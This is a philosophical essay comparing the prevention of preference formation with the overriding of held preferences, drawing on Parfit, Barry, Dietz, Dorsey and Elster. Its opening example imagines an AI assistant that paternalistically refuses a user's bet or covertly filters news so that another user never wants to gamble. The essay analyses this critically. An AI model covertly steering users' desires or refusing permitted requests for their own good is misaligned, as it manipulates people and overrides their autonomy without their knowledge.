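# Preventing a preference from forming versus overriding it once held

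## What it means to prevent a preference and to override one

Overriding a preference means keeping a person from getting something they now prefer. Preventing a preference means keeping a person from forming one they would otherwise have held. Either way, the person ends up without the thing. Philosophers and political theorists have long argued over whether the two are morally equivalent, usually with parents, doctors, advertisers or governments in mind. The question now also applies to AI systems, since recommender feeds and assistants influence what people see every day and so, over time, some of what they come to want.

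An AI assistant could override a user's preference for gambling or prevent one from forming. Suppose one user asks the assistant to put £50 on tonight's football match, and it refuses. Another user lets the same assistant choose their news and plan their evenings. The assistant leaves out the odds, the tipsters and the stories about friends who won, so this user, who would otherwise have taken up betting that spring, never thinks of it. Neither user places a bet through the assistant, but the first is annoyed, argues, and perhaps opens a betting site themselves, while the second has a pleasant evening.

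### Preferences, desires and satisfaction

A preference is a person's ranking of one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a person's comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Logicians write $X \succ Y$ for a strict preference and $X \sim Y$ for indifference. A person can also have no ranking at all. Someone who has never considered betting has a gap in their ranking between a bet and a quiet night in, which is different from being indifferent between them. The entry sorts such gaps by how they could close. Some could close in only one way, because reflection or better information would uncover a preference the person already had. Others could close in several ways, with nothing yet settling which, and a few may never close.

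A desire is a favourable attitude to a single thing. According to the most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Rival theories focus on pleasure, on the thing seeming good, on how it draws attention, or on the desire's role in learning from reward. If desires have strengths, preferences follow from them. For example, a user who wants a deposit for a flat more than they want to place a small bet will, other things equal, prefer to save.

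*Desire's Own Reasons* states that a desire for x is satisfied if and only if x obtains. If x does not obtain, the desire is frustrated. Satisfaction is therefore not a feeling, and a user who receives a forged receipt for a bet that the assistant never placed has a frustrated desire without knowing it. It can also be hard to say what x is. In the encyclopedia's example, Nora desires tea. She may want to possess a cup or to drink one, and to do so soon or some day, and different events would satisfy each of these desires.

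### How people and systems do each of these things

Overriding takes at least three forms. The assistant can refuse to help, which leaves the user free to place the bet another way. It can block the bet, for example by locking the betting app on the user's phone. Or it can substitute something else, by placing the bet in play money or moving the £50 into savings. Whether substitution overrides the preference depends on what the user wanted. Play money may satisfy a wish for some suspense during the match, but not a wish to win £200.

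Preventing has more varied forms, and they differ a good deal in how far they reach into the person:

- Removing the option, so that there is nothing to develop a taste for. A phone that has never been able to run a betting app is an example.
- Withholding the experience or the information from which the want would grow, such as a first small win, or the knowledge that a friend made money.
- Changing the surroundings, for instance by filling Saturday afternoons with something else or introducing the user to people who do not bet.
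- Altering the disposition itself, with a drug or with conditioning, so that the same sights and the same friends no longer produce the want.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) sketches a causal framework that helps explain why the milder methods on this list could work. In this framework, a person's abilities, the environment in which they choose, and their past behaviour shape their preferences. People tend to like what comes easily to them. Behaviour and preference also influence each other, and often the behaviour comes first, as when someone bets once for company and only afterwards wants to bet. Preventing the first bet may remove the cause of the later want. The encyclopedia's entry on desire describes a similar process by which people may come to want things as ends in themselves. For example, a small child who is repeatedly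 fed and changed when its mother appears comes to want her presence for its own sake.

The same act can override some people's preferences and keep other people's from forming. If an app store drops every betting app, it overrides the preferences of people who already bet and prevents the preferences of people who would have started next year. Whether a policy prevents or overrides a preference therefore depends on whose preference it is and when the policy takes effect.

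### Weak wants, lapsed wants and the want not to be changed

Suppose a user feels a faint inclination to bet, and the assistant changes the subject until it fades. The assistant has frustrated a slight want that the user already held, and has also prevented it from growing into a strong one. It seems best to count both effects. Research on nudges, small changes in presentation that steer a choice without forbidding anything, suggests that people without a settled preference deserve particular attention. *Are Health Nudges (Dis)Empowering?* uses a distinction by the philosophers Nys and Engelen between people who on reflection favour the option a nudge promotes, people who on reflection dislike it, and people with no clear preference. A nudge merely reminds those who favour the option, and those who dislike it can resist, so the risk to autonomy falls chiefly on the undecided.

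Lapsed wants are harder to classify. Philosophers distinguish an occurrent desire, which is active in a person's mind at the moment, from a standing desire, which is not. In the encyclopedia's example, Ben may want new skates for two or three months but think of them only now and then. If a former bettor has a standing desire to bet, an assistant that hides every reminder leaves the desire in place and helps to frustrate it. If the desire is gone, hiding the reminders prevents a new one from forming. Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real, and on their view the assistant prevents a new desire in both cases. Critics object that standing desires are needed to explain too many things, such as why Nora notices an unfamiliar tin of tea on a counter. She notices it because she already wanted, without thinking about it, to know what tea was available.

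The most consequential borderline case is a preference about preferences, which Franklin and colleagues divide into two kinds. A meta-preference is a preference over one's own preferences, as when someone wishes they did not have a prejudice. A preference-change preference is about how preferences form, as when someone would rather learn about gambling than have someone quietly filter it out. A user can be content with not wanting to bet and still object to how that came about. For such a user, covert steering prevents one preference by overriding another, so the claim that prevention frustrates nobody is false. How often it is false is an empirical question. Many people would probably say that they do not want software shaping their desires without their knowledge, but the strength of that preference varies, as does how it compares with their other preferences. Franklin and colleagues caution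 that a weak meta-preference should not automatically take priority over a strong ordinary one.

The same idea explains why some prevention is unobjectionable. People deliberately curb their own future appetites, sometimes by arranging their surroundings. A user who tells the assistant to keep betting out of sight is asking it to prevent the desire to bet.

### Paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only reason for the act is a belief that it will benefit them. Refusing a bet meets all three conditions if the refusal removes a choice the user was entitled to and the assistant's designers had only the user's welfare in mind.

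Whether prevention can be paternalistic depends on the definition. *Paternalistic persuasion* quotes the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who define paternalism as intentionally overriding someone's preferences or actions for their benefit. If someone never formed the preference, the paternalist has nothing to override, unless the person has a preference about being influenced. The three-part definition covers prevention more easily, because it requires a lack of consent rather than opposition to the person's expressed will, and the entry allows that the person may be unaware of what is going on. But it also requires interference, which is harder to establish. The entry describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and so leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear that the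 father interfered with anything. It is similarly unclear that an assistant interferes with anything when it omits betting odds from a news digest. The three-part definition still seems better, since the narrower one would let a paternalist escape the label by acting before the preference forms.

Means paternalism serves the ends a person already has, while ends paternalism replaces them. If a driver really prefers safety to convenience but does not buckle up, a seatbelt law makes them use a means to their own end. If a motorcyclist really prefers the wind in their hair to extra safety, a helmet law rests on the judgement that they are wrong about what matters. The encyclopedia calls the corresponding positions weak and strong paternalism, respectively.

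Whether an interference serves a user's end depends on how that end is described. Almost any interference serves "a good life", but almost none serves "a bet on this match". Prevention raises a further difficulty when the person would have wanted something for its own sake. Preventing someone from ever loving horse racing partly settles which ends they will have, even if the motive was to protect their savings. This difficulty doesn't arise with instrumental wants. If a user would have wanted to bet only because they mistakenly believed it would pay the rent, preventing that want leaves their end of paying the rent unchanged. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* reports that writers often use "algorithmic paternalism" for AI systems built to determine and maximise people's best interests, though deeper analyses are rare.

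### Manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. The assistant manipulates the user if it invents a story about a friend ruined by gambling to put the user off the idea. A truthful explanation of how a bookmaker's margin works could also keep the user from wanting to gamble, but it would not be manipulation.

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) groups the theories by whether they stress bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. Each has trouble with some familiar example. Theories of covert influence miss nagging and guilt trips, which are hardly hidden. Trickery explains Iago's treatment of Othello but not peer pressure, which can work without a trick. The remark most relevant to prevention is one the entry quotes from Joseph Raz,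 who wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Open refusal is therefore easier to defend against the charge of manipulation than covert steering, because it leaves the user's reasoning intact.

Some influence is unavoidable, but that does not make it acceptable to choose an influence for its effect. A designer therefore cannot defend deliberate selection by saying that something has to fill the screen and every selection influences the user. The entry gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but Jones still may not bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

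Software also raises a problem about intent. An algorithm can try many layouts and notifications, keep those that increase some target metric, and may settle on a method that anyone would call manipulative if a person used it. Some theorists deny that manipulation requires intent, some conclude that the algorithm does not strictly manipulate, and others blame the designers for taking too little care. A definition based on mechanism allows at least part of the assessment to proceed without settling that dispute.

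Many philosophers think there is a presumption against manipulation, though few hold that it is always wrong, all things considered. Good results for the person do not automatically remove that presumption. Suppose a friend manipulates someone out of returning to an abusive partner. Even if the friend acted rightly on balance, an honest method that worked would have been better.

### What would otherwise have happened

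A refusal leaves a record of the request, the time and the reply, but prevention does not, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the steered user would never have taken up betting anyway, the assistant filtered their news but did not prevent a preference from forming.

The comparison also needs a stated alternative. The user might have had no assistant, used one that picked stories at random, or spent the spring seeing a bookmaker's advertisements. The wish to bet could arise in one of these histories but not the others. None of them is free of influence, since friends, habits and parents shape preferences too. AI researchers have tried to define one such alternative precisely, as a no-influence baseline, which is how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. If the person's ranking had a gap that could have closed in several ways,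 there may be no fact about which preference the assistant prevented, only a range of preferences it made less likely. Comparing large groups of users can show that a filter reduced betting by some amount, but usually can't identify the people who would have bet.

### The puzzle

Preventing a preference seems kinder than overriding it, because the refused user has a frustrated desire and the steered user has none, unless they also wanted not to be steered. If going without something is bad for a person because it frustrates a desire, the refusal harms the user and the steering does not. The steered user may still have missed a benefit if gaining a new desire and then satisfying it makes a person better off, but that is disputed.

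But the refused user can object, and the objection may reveal that the assistant misread a harmless £5 office sweepstake, or that the user has thought about gambling more carefully than the designers have. The steered user has no occasion to object, so a mistake about them can go uncorrected for years. Political theory has a version of this worry. Lukes (2012) distinguishes power that prevails in open conflicts between people's preferences from power that keeps grievances off the agenda. In both, the losing side still has its preferences. Lukes is best known for adding a further dimension, and according to Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013), he suggests that "the supreme exercise of power" is to shape what other people think and want, so that they comply without a fight. On that view, the steered user's contentment is no evidence that all is well, since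 successful steering would produce it anyway. But contentment isn't evidence of wrongdoing either, because a child whose parents never let gambling into the house may be just as content, and few people would call that domination.

So silence settles little, and the details of a case have to decide. Five questions bring them out.

1. Whose preference loses? It may be one the person holds now, one they would have held later, or a standing want not to be changed.
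2. Would the prevented want have been satisfied? Preventing a hopeless longing spares someone a frustration. Preventing a want they could easily have fulfilled spares them nothing of the kind.
3. By what means did someone prevent it? Accurate odds, a missing option, a lie and a drug can all produce a person who does not bet.
4. Whose standard judges the result? The candidates include the person as they were, the person as they now are, the person they would have become, and whoever did the steering.
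5. Can the person or anyone else reverse it? A user can contest a refusal the same evening, but can switch off a filter only if they know that it exists.

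## A pill that replaces a person's desires

Philosophers have mostly approached prevention through the opposite case, asking whether giving someone a new desire and then satisfying it benefits that person. If it does, preventing a desire can deprive someone of a benefit. The standard examples use imaginary drugs that change desires instantly and reliably, to exclude other considerations.

In a 2006 essay on desire formation, Richard Arneson imagines being married to Sam, committed to particular friends and relatives, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace all of these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires would bring him more satisfaction over his whole life than the old ones.

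In an example Derek Parfit gave in 1984, an injection adds a desire without changing the person's other desires. The person wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful, although an hour's delay would bring great pain. The drug is always available, so the addict satisfies the desire at once each day and then lives as before. Parfit supposes that the addict always regrets the addiction and would rather not have it, but wants each morning's dose more strongly. If adding up satisfied desires measures how well a life goes, the injection improves this person's life, a conclusion Parfit found implausible.

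Christoph Fehige gives an even smaller example, in which somebody paints the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. Fehige asks whether this does Kate a favour.

Parfit's case is weaker evidence than it looks because it involves a compulsion. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, proposes that a desire counts towards well-being only if its object genuinely appeals to the person, not if the person is merely disposed to pursue it. On this view, the daily craving may add nothing to well-being, and the case leaves open whether a new desire for something that genuinely appeals would be a benefit. Parfit's remedy was to count only global preferences, which concern a life, or a large part of one, as a whole. Heathwood replies that someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto themselves to save five strangers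 may prefer that outcome overall, even though it is plainly not the best one for them.

Kate's case involves no craving or threat of pain, so it isolates the issue better. But so little is at stake in the colour of a tree that it is hard to tell whether the intuition is that Kate gains nothing or that she gains almost nothing.

### Rawls's bare persons and Barry's reply

In 1982, John Rawls objected to utilitarianism on the grounds that, if satisfaction is what matters, people should be prepared to take up any new aim, and to abandon any attachment or loyalty, whenever doing so would bring more satisfaction overall. He called such people "bare persons". It is hard to see how a bare person could cherish a spouse, since a pill that changed their desires would be reason enough to leave whenever it would bring more satisfaction overall.

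Barry (1989), in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, defended desire-based theories against this charge. Dietz (2023) explains in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* that Barry accepted the charge would hold if the goal were for each person to have as many satisfied desires as possible. But Barry thought a more plausible goal was for "the wants that I actually have to be satisfied". This view was modelled on a slogan from population ethics, that one should favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people. Barry's counterpart was to favour "making desires satisfied" but be neutral about "making satisfied desires".

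Barry also borrowed an example from a film comedy in which an unsuccessful songwriter makes a pact with the Devil for success. The Devil puts him into the body of an established rock star, while somebody else takes over his old house and his wife. The songwriter complains that this is not what he bargained for, and Barry agrees, because the songwriter wanted to keep his own life and only have his songs become hits.

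*Actual Preferences, Actual People* (1991), a response to Barry, argues that wants are not "disembodied entities" with moral claims of their own, so utilitarians should care about how life goes for the people who have them. This seems right, but it doesn't settle what to say about the pill, because gaining a new want can also improve a person's life. Someone who learns to love the cello at forty may well be better off for it.

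### The proactive and reactive views

Dietz calls the two positions the proactive and reactive views. On the proactive view, a person benefits directly from acquiring a new desire that is then satisfied. On the reactive view, a person benefits directly only from the satisfaction of desires they already have. Both sides accept that a new desire can be useful indirectly, as a taste for running may be for someone who already wants to be healthy.

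Some common judgements support the proactive view. People think they do a friend a favour by introducing them to a dish or hobby the friend will come to love, and someone who cares about almost nothing seems to lack something. The reactive view can explain part of this, since the friend probably already wanted enjoyment and company, and may have been disposed to like the hobby before trying it. This explanation works less well for the value of staying alive. A newborn has no desires about the distant future, and a heartbroken lover may have lost theirs, yet both would lose a great deal by dying. On the proactive view, they would lose the satisfaction of the desires they would have formed.

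Giving someone a desire that will certainly be frustrated seems to harm them. If it does, symmetry gives us some reason to think that giving them a desire that will be satisfied benefits them. Reactive theorists have to resist the second claim without giving up the first.

The argument for the reactive view starts from the idea that people should adjust their beliefs to fit the world, but adjust the world to fit their desires. Changing one's desires to match the facts can therefore look like cheating, much like changing the facts to make one's beliefs true. Connie Rosati adds that what is good for someone must suit that person. If hypnosis or indoctrination makes someone care about something, Rosati thinks it does not suit that person, because somebody has made the person fit it. The reactive view will appeal to people who value autonomy and to followers of Hume, who held that reason serves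 desires and cannot tell anyone which ones to have.

However, the complaint about cheating proves less than it seems to. Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that aiming at satisfaction by changing preferences seems morally right in some cases. Yu (2022) gives a plausible example in *Hidden Desires* of a man who badly wants to be taller but cannot grow. If he came to want the height he already has, he would be rid of a permanent frustration, and it is hard to believe he would be cheating himself.

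### Two tests

Dietz thinks any version of the reactive view should pass two tests. One example illustrates both. A hypnotist makes a woman want to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*, the medieval French epic.

The hypnosis itself may not have benefited her, but now that she wants the book, owning it would, and she has a reason to buy it. Dietz uses the name Post-Acquisition Benefit for the principle that once a person has acquired a desire, satisfying it makes them better off, whatever its origin.

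In Bystander Benefit, a bystander knows the day before the hypnosis that it will happen. The bystander cannot stop it but can order the book to arrive afterwards. Ordering the book also seems to benefit the woman who will be hypnotized, even though she does not want it yet.

Both principles are hard to deny, and together they imply that satisfying the implanted desire adds to the woman's well-being. If so, the hypnotist who implants the desire and supplies the book has apparently made her better off, which the reactive view denies.

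### Antifrustrationism

Fehige avoids the problem by denying that satisfying a desire is ever good in itself. On his view, antifrustrationism, a frustrated desire is bad for a person and a satisfied one is merely not bad. Peter Singer compares the idea to a ledger in which each new desire enters a debit and satisfying it cancels the debit. Antifrustrationism passes both tests. It implies that the hypnotist does not benefit the woman by creating a desire and then satisfying it, but that the bystander does benefit her by satisfying a desire that somebody else is about to create.

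Antifrustrationism is extremely pessimistic. It implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never having been born, and that a wonderful life with one unmet wish is worse than never having been born. Fehige accepts this, but few others will. Dietz adds that antifrustrationism misses the point of the reactive view, which was that nothing is good or bad for people apart from what they care about. Antifrustrationism treats frustration as a hedonist might treat pain, as an evil that everyone should minimise whether or not they mind having unmet desires.

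Supporters of antifrustrationism have an argument from rational choice. Compare three outcomes that differ only in one preference:

- A: the person has the preference and gets everything it asks for.
- B: the person has the preference but gets only part of what it asks for, or none of it.
- C: the person never has the preference.

When all three options are available, choosing B is irrational, because A would have been better by the standard of the preference that exists in B. Choosing C is not irrational, because that preference doesn't exist in C. If every permissible option ranks above every impermissible one, and this ranking stays the same when the menu changes, then C is better than B even when A is unavailable. The preference still gives no reason to rank A above C. Together, these two conclusions are antifrustrationism. The assumption that the ranking stays fixed is doubtful. B was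 irrational only because A was available, and it isn't obvious why B should still rank below C when A is not.

Supporters of antifrustrationism also argue that the proactive view is the one that disregards people's wishes, because it can imply that we should leave an existing interest unsatisfied, against the person's wishes, in order to create and satisfy a stronger one. But antifrustrationism can similarly imply that we should leave an existing interest partly unsatisfied to prevent a new one from forming, if the new one would be frustrated badly enough. Supporters reply that this at least prevents a frustration that would otherwise have occurred.

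Smith and Black reach a similar result for duties in *The morality of creating and eliminating duties*. They argue that perverse conclusions follow if fulfilled duties have positive value. Their view seems plausible for promises. Keeping a promise matters, but making hundreds of trivial promises in order to keep them doesn't improve the world.

### Counting only some desires

Other attempts accept that satisfaction can be good and try to exclude the troublesome desires. One obvious proposal is to exclude desires with the wrong kind of cause, such as those produced by hypnosis or an infomercial, and adaptive preferences, which people form when better options seem out of reach. But if the hypnotised woman's desire never counts, the book never benefits her, so the proposal fails Post-Acquisition Benefit. It also implies that acquiring more satisfied desires makes people better off, provided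 the desires have acceptable causes, which is a restricted version of the proactive view.

Actualism excludes merely possible desires. Actualists judge how well off someone would have been in another course of events by how far it would have satisfied the desires the person actually has. Suppose the hypnotist implants the desire and buys the book. The purchase benefits the woman but the hypnosis does not, because her actual desire would also have been satisfied if she had received the book without ever wanting it. This implies that an unwanted book would have been good for her. Eden Lin points out a more dramatic consequence, that someone could count as well off in a life that frustrated every desire they had in it, as long as that life contained what they actually want. And before acting, the hypnotist can still correctly predict that she will benefit if the hypnosis goes ahead and will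 not if it doesn't.

Another option is to count a desire only once it exists. This explains why the hypnosis doesn't look like a benefit beforehand, while the book does afterwards. But it doesn't explain why it makes sense to save money that one doesn't yet care about but will later want. The same life would also be better or worse depending on when it is judged, even if every fact about it stayed the same. And the bystander's order would not count as a benefit when the bystander places it.

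Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would endorse after careful, informed reflection. If the reflection starts from the woman's present self, she may well not endorse wanting the book, but only because she does not want it yet. The problems of ignoring future desires then return. If her future selves count as well, the hypnotised self may endorse the desire on reflection, and creating the desire once more looks like a benefit.

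Dietz's most promising proposal, the choice-relative view, gives the right result in both tests. On this view, satisfying a desire benefits someone, from the perspective of an evaluator at a given time, only if whether the desire exists does not depend on what the evaluator does at that time. The hypnotist must ignore the desire while deciding, because its existence depends on that decision. The bystander must count it because it will exist whatever the bystander does, and the hypnotist must also count it once the hypnosis is over.

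On this proposal, however, the woman has no single level of well-being. Her life might be going well from her sister's perspective and badly from her doctor's, simply because the doctor has the power to change her desires. The hypnotist will look back on the hypnosis as a benefit, even though it was not one at the time. Worse, the woman has no control over whether the desire forms, so from her own perspective it counts from the start. She should therefore regard the hypnosis as good for her, while the hypnotist should not. This is an odd result for a theory that was appealing because it respected her point of view. Dietz presents the proposal mainly to show how much defenders of the reactive view would have to accept.

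*The Desire Machine* describes minor neurosurgery that makes a person want everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates the patient again, but the patient also loses any motive to act and becomes lethargic. A rule that people should change their desires only in ways that make the whole set more coherent is not a good answer, because an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of a five-year-old's, and a person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent. The paper's preferred answer to such cases is that satisfying a desire does a person more good the more fitting the desire is, meaning the more worth wanting its object is for that person. Wanting all the world's injustice is not fitting, so satisfying that desire does the patient little or no good.

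On this account, preventing an unfitting desire deprives a person of very little. This view will appeal to anyone who thinks Arneson's narrator should refuse the pill, but it requires someone to judge what is worth wanting by a standard that does not come from the person's own desires.

### What the theories imply about prevention

So far the debate has been about creating desires. To consider preventing one, suppose the woman would come to want the book with a strength of 5 if nobody interfered. On the proactive view, a satisfied desire scores plus its strength and a frustrated one scores minus its strength. Someone might prevent the desire, and then she never gets a copy. If the desire forms, either she gets the book or someone refuses to give it to her.

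Dietz states the choice-relative rule only for satisfaction, so it needs an extension to cover the refusal. One extension also ignores frustration whenever the desire depends on the evaluator's choice, while another always counts frustration.

| View | Desire prevented, no book | Formed and satisfied | Formed and frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive view | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| Antifrustrationism | 0 | 0 | −5 |
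| Actualism, if the desire never actually forms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actualism, if the desire actually forms | −5 | +5 | −5 |
| Choice-relative, for the person deciding whether it forms, ignoring frustration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice-relative, for the person deciding whether it forms, counting frustration | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Choice-relative, for a bystander or anyone judging later | 0 | +5 | −5 |

The theories agree that once the woman wants the book, overriding her desire leaves her worse off than letting her have the book, by 5 points on antifrustrationism and by 10 on the others. On the choice-relative view, this is because the person refusing her the book can no longer determine whether the desire exists.

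The views differ on whether prevention forgoes a benefit. If she would have got the book, preventing the desire leaves her 5 points worse off on the proactive view and no worse off on antifrustrationism. She is also no worse off under actualism, because a desire that never forms never counts. On the choice-relative view, the person who prevents the desire sees no loss at the time, but a bystander sees a loss of 5, and the preventer will see the same loss tomorrow.

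If she could never have got the book, prevention leaves her 5 points better off on both the proactive view and antifrustrationism. More strangely, actualism implies that if the desire forms, she would be wrong to say she would have been better off never wanting the book, because her actual desire would have gone unmet in that history too. The choice-relative view gives the sensible verdict only if frustration always counts. Otherwise, someone deciding whether to implant a hopeless longing can regard it as harmless. Counting frustration but not satisfaction avoids this problem, but it gives the person deciding the same scores as antifrustrationism, and the asymmetry needs an explanation.

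### Dorsey on reasons for action

In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, Dorsey (2018) tries to protect a person's existing aims without changing the theory of well-being. The main example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and needs only to take the last set of tests. Instead, she could take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a highly regarded pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would get what she wanted and be equally well off either way, but thinks Faith owes it to herself to take the tests.

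The explanation separates how well off a person is from what they have prudential reason to do, meaning reason based on their own good. On Dorsey's account, prudential reasons favour an action if it promotes something the person desires independently of that action. Becoming an astronaut meets this condition, but staying a pilot does not, since Faith would want that only because she took the pill. Tying reasons to particular actions also avoids the relativity of the choice-relative view. It isn't odd to have no reason to give someone a desire but to have a reason to satisfy it once they have it.

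In a variant of Arneson's case, an athlete can pursue Olympic ambitions with mixed success, or take a pill and be content with minimal competence at shuffleboard. On Dorsey's account, the pill would give the athlete a higher level of well-being, but Dorsey still calls it a "terrible tragedy". Dietz objects that anyone who finds it a tragedy surely thinks the pill makes the athlete worse off. If it made the athlete better off, Dietz sees no reason why concern for the athlete's own good would count against it. Dietz allows that there may be reasons of another kind, such as being true to oneself or respecting someone's autonomy, but these compete with well-being and will sometimes lose.

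Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change…*, challenges the verdict about Faith by replacing the pill with a little more thought. Faith currently prefers to be an astronaut, but would prefer to be a pilot if she reflected for longer. The structure is the same, yet it seems wrong to say she has more reason to stop thinking. Heathwood then gives a case without the glamour of space travel or the years of ambition. Riesen must paint his house white or grey. He prefers white, but would prefer grey after more thought. He will be glad of whichever he picks, and it seems not to matter what he does.

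Heathwood's other case is harder still for Dorsey. Steven is severely depressed and will spend the rest of his life in cold Fargo, North Dakota. Either of two drugs would cure him, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm. He doesn't now care about the weather or about what he will later prefer. Clearly he should take the drug that will make him like the cold. But if desires that depend on the choice cannot supply reasons, it is unclear what reason he has to take that drug rather than the other. This is probably the best argument in the debate that preferences nobody yet has can matter to what one should do now.

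Dorsey's rule is also ambiguous when the action prevents a desire. Heathwood reads it as counting only what a person has wanted or will want whether or not the action occurs. A prevented desire fails that condition, so it doesn't count against preventing it. But "independently of the action" could mean what the person would want if the action did not occur. Then the desire to own the book does count, because the woman would have had it without the action. This reading makes prevention look much more like overriding, but it requires a baseline of what the person would otherwise want. Dorsey accepts that sometimes no fact settles what a person's future preferences would be, and concludes that their prudential obligations are then indeterminate too.

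### Desires the examples leave out

Yu agrees that Faith should refuse the pill but thinks the ordinary desire theory can explain why. Besides a job, real people in her position usually want to keep the desires that make them who they are, to avoid having their minds changed artificially, and to live a meaningful life. Readers assume that Faith has such desires too.

In a simple model, Faith has a desire of strength 5 to be an astronaut and a hidden desire of strength 3 to keep that ambition. Taking the tests satisfies both and scores 8. The pill gives her a satisfied desire of strength 5 to be a pilot but frustrates the hidden desire, so it scores 2. If the pill also gave her a desire of strength 3 to have lost her old ambition, it would still score only 5. If that added desire had a strength of 6, the two options would tie at 8. Yu accepts that the theory is then neutral between them, and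 suggests that self-respect might still give Faith a reason to take the tests. Someone with no hidden desires should also be neutral, like a small child who could either have chocolate ice cream or come to want vanilla and have that.

This seems the simplest account of the pill cases, and it also applies to prevention. Suppose the woman who would have wanted the book also has a standing desire, of strength 3, that nobody secretly steer what she wants. Secretly preventing her desire for the book frustrates that standing desire, while openly refusing her the book satisfies it but frustrates her desire for the book.

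| View | Secret prevention | Open refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive view | −3 | +3 − 5 = −2 |
| Antifrustrationism | −3 | −5 |

On the proactive view, the refusal is now slightly better for her than the prevention, as it is whenever her desire not to be steered is more than half as strong as the desire that would be prevented. On antifrustrationism, the refusal is better only if her desire not to be steered is the stronger of the two. So two people who agree about how much she minds being steered can still disagree about which treatment is worse.

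### Preference-affecting views

Some philosophers think this still gives created desires too much weight. If a pill can make up for erasing someone's love for their spouse by producing enough satisfaction of another kind, the person's existing attachments are replaceable. Preference-affecting views rule this out by applying Barry's slogan to ethics in general. They favour satisfying preferences and are neutral about creating satisfied ones for their own sake.

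The positive argument appeals to the rule that we should treat others as they want to be treated. Forcing the pill on Arneson's narrator breaks this rule when it happens, but withholding it never does, because the narrator never forms the preferences that would have favored it. A utilitarian may reply that people are often wrong about what is best for them. Defenders accept this, but say that such mistakes usually involve neglecting attitudes the person has now or will have anyway, as when a teenager ignores what they will want when they are older. The attitudes the pill produces, by contrast, will exist only if someone administers it.

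Defenders doubt that a moral constraint against tampering with people's minds could explain equally well what is wrong with giving the pill. If the pill were better for the narrator, it would be unclear what the constraint protected, or why anyone should stop a third party from giving the pill. Defenders agree that violating consent damages trust and tends to turn out badly, but regard these as additional reasons. Another reply is that lives with such different desires cannot be compared. Arneson drew a similar conclusion, that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, one should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. But then there would be no reason to keep the pill out of the friend's reach.

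Critics ask at what time people's wishes count. If only their wishes at the moment of decision matter, it is right to ignore preferences that will predictably change. If the wishes that matter are those they would have over a lifetime without any intervention, there is no reason to stop someone who is about to mistake the pill for a sweet. Others suggest a hybrid view, in which the pill is bad because it partly replaces the person, but a very large gain can outweigh this loss of identity and justify the change.

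What a preference-affecting view implies about prevention depends largely on which preferences it includes. If it includes only those that will exist whatever anyone does, then a preventable desire never counts, and allowing a hopeless longing to form is no worse than preventing it. That seems as mistaken as the idea that implanting such a longing would be harmless. A more plausible version counts the frustration of any desire that does form, but doesn't count forming the desire as a benefit. This version is close to antifrustrationism for desires that depend on the choice, though it can still treat satisfying existing desires as a positive good.

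### Giving a new mind its preferences

Arneson's narrator already has attachments when someone offers the pill, but a newly made mind has none. Suppose a company could build a household robot that suffered whenever it saw violet. Leaving the aversion out of the design would frustrate nobody. Once the robot existed, refusing to remove lavender and purple paintings from the house would override a preference it held, and its suffering would put moral pressure on everyone around it. Some philosophers call this moral hijacking, and many people would say that the company, and perhaps those who benefit from the robot, should bear the burden. A filter on the robot's camera might help, unless the robot also wanted to see its surroundings accurately. Removing the aversion later would end the suffering, but this would be a version of Arneson's pill, which the robot might not want to take.

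## Wants that shrink to fit the available options

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach the grapes hanging above it, decides that they are sour, and walks away. The fox stops wanting the grapes without anyone drugging or hypnotizing it. Many human wants probably disappear in the same way, or never form, because what people would want is out of reach.

Elster's 1982 essay *Sour grapes* uses the fable of the fox and the grapes to criticise utilitarians, who judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. Suppose someone must decide whether to keep the fox away from the grapes. On a simple count of wants, keeping it away frustrates no want, since the fox thinks the grapes are sour and doesn't want them. But the fox thinks so only because it is convinced that it will never get them. The exclusion has removed the want that would have counted against it, so it is hard to justify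 the exclusion by the fox's preferences.

The theories from the pill debate differ on what the fox loses. On the proactive view, missing the grapes can count as a loss, because with access to them the fox would have wanted them and satisfied that want. Under antifrustrationism, only the fox's brief disappointment before it gave up counts, so a fox that had never wanted grapes would have lost nothing.

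### Resignation, learning and planning

Elster calls the fox's change of mind adaptive preference formation. Wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with, and an unconscious process relieves the tension by reducing what the person wants. Elster compares this process to the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash. It usually works by lowering people's opinion of what they cannot have, and it tends to go too far, leaving them wanting less than they could get.

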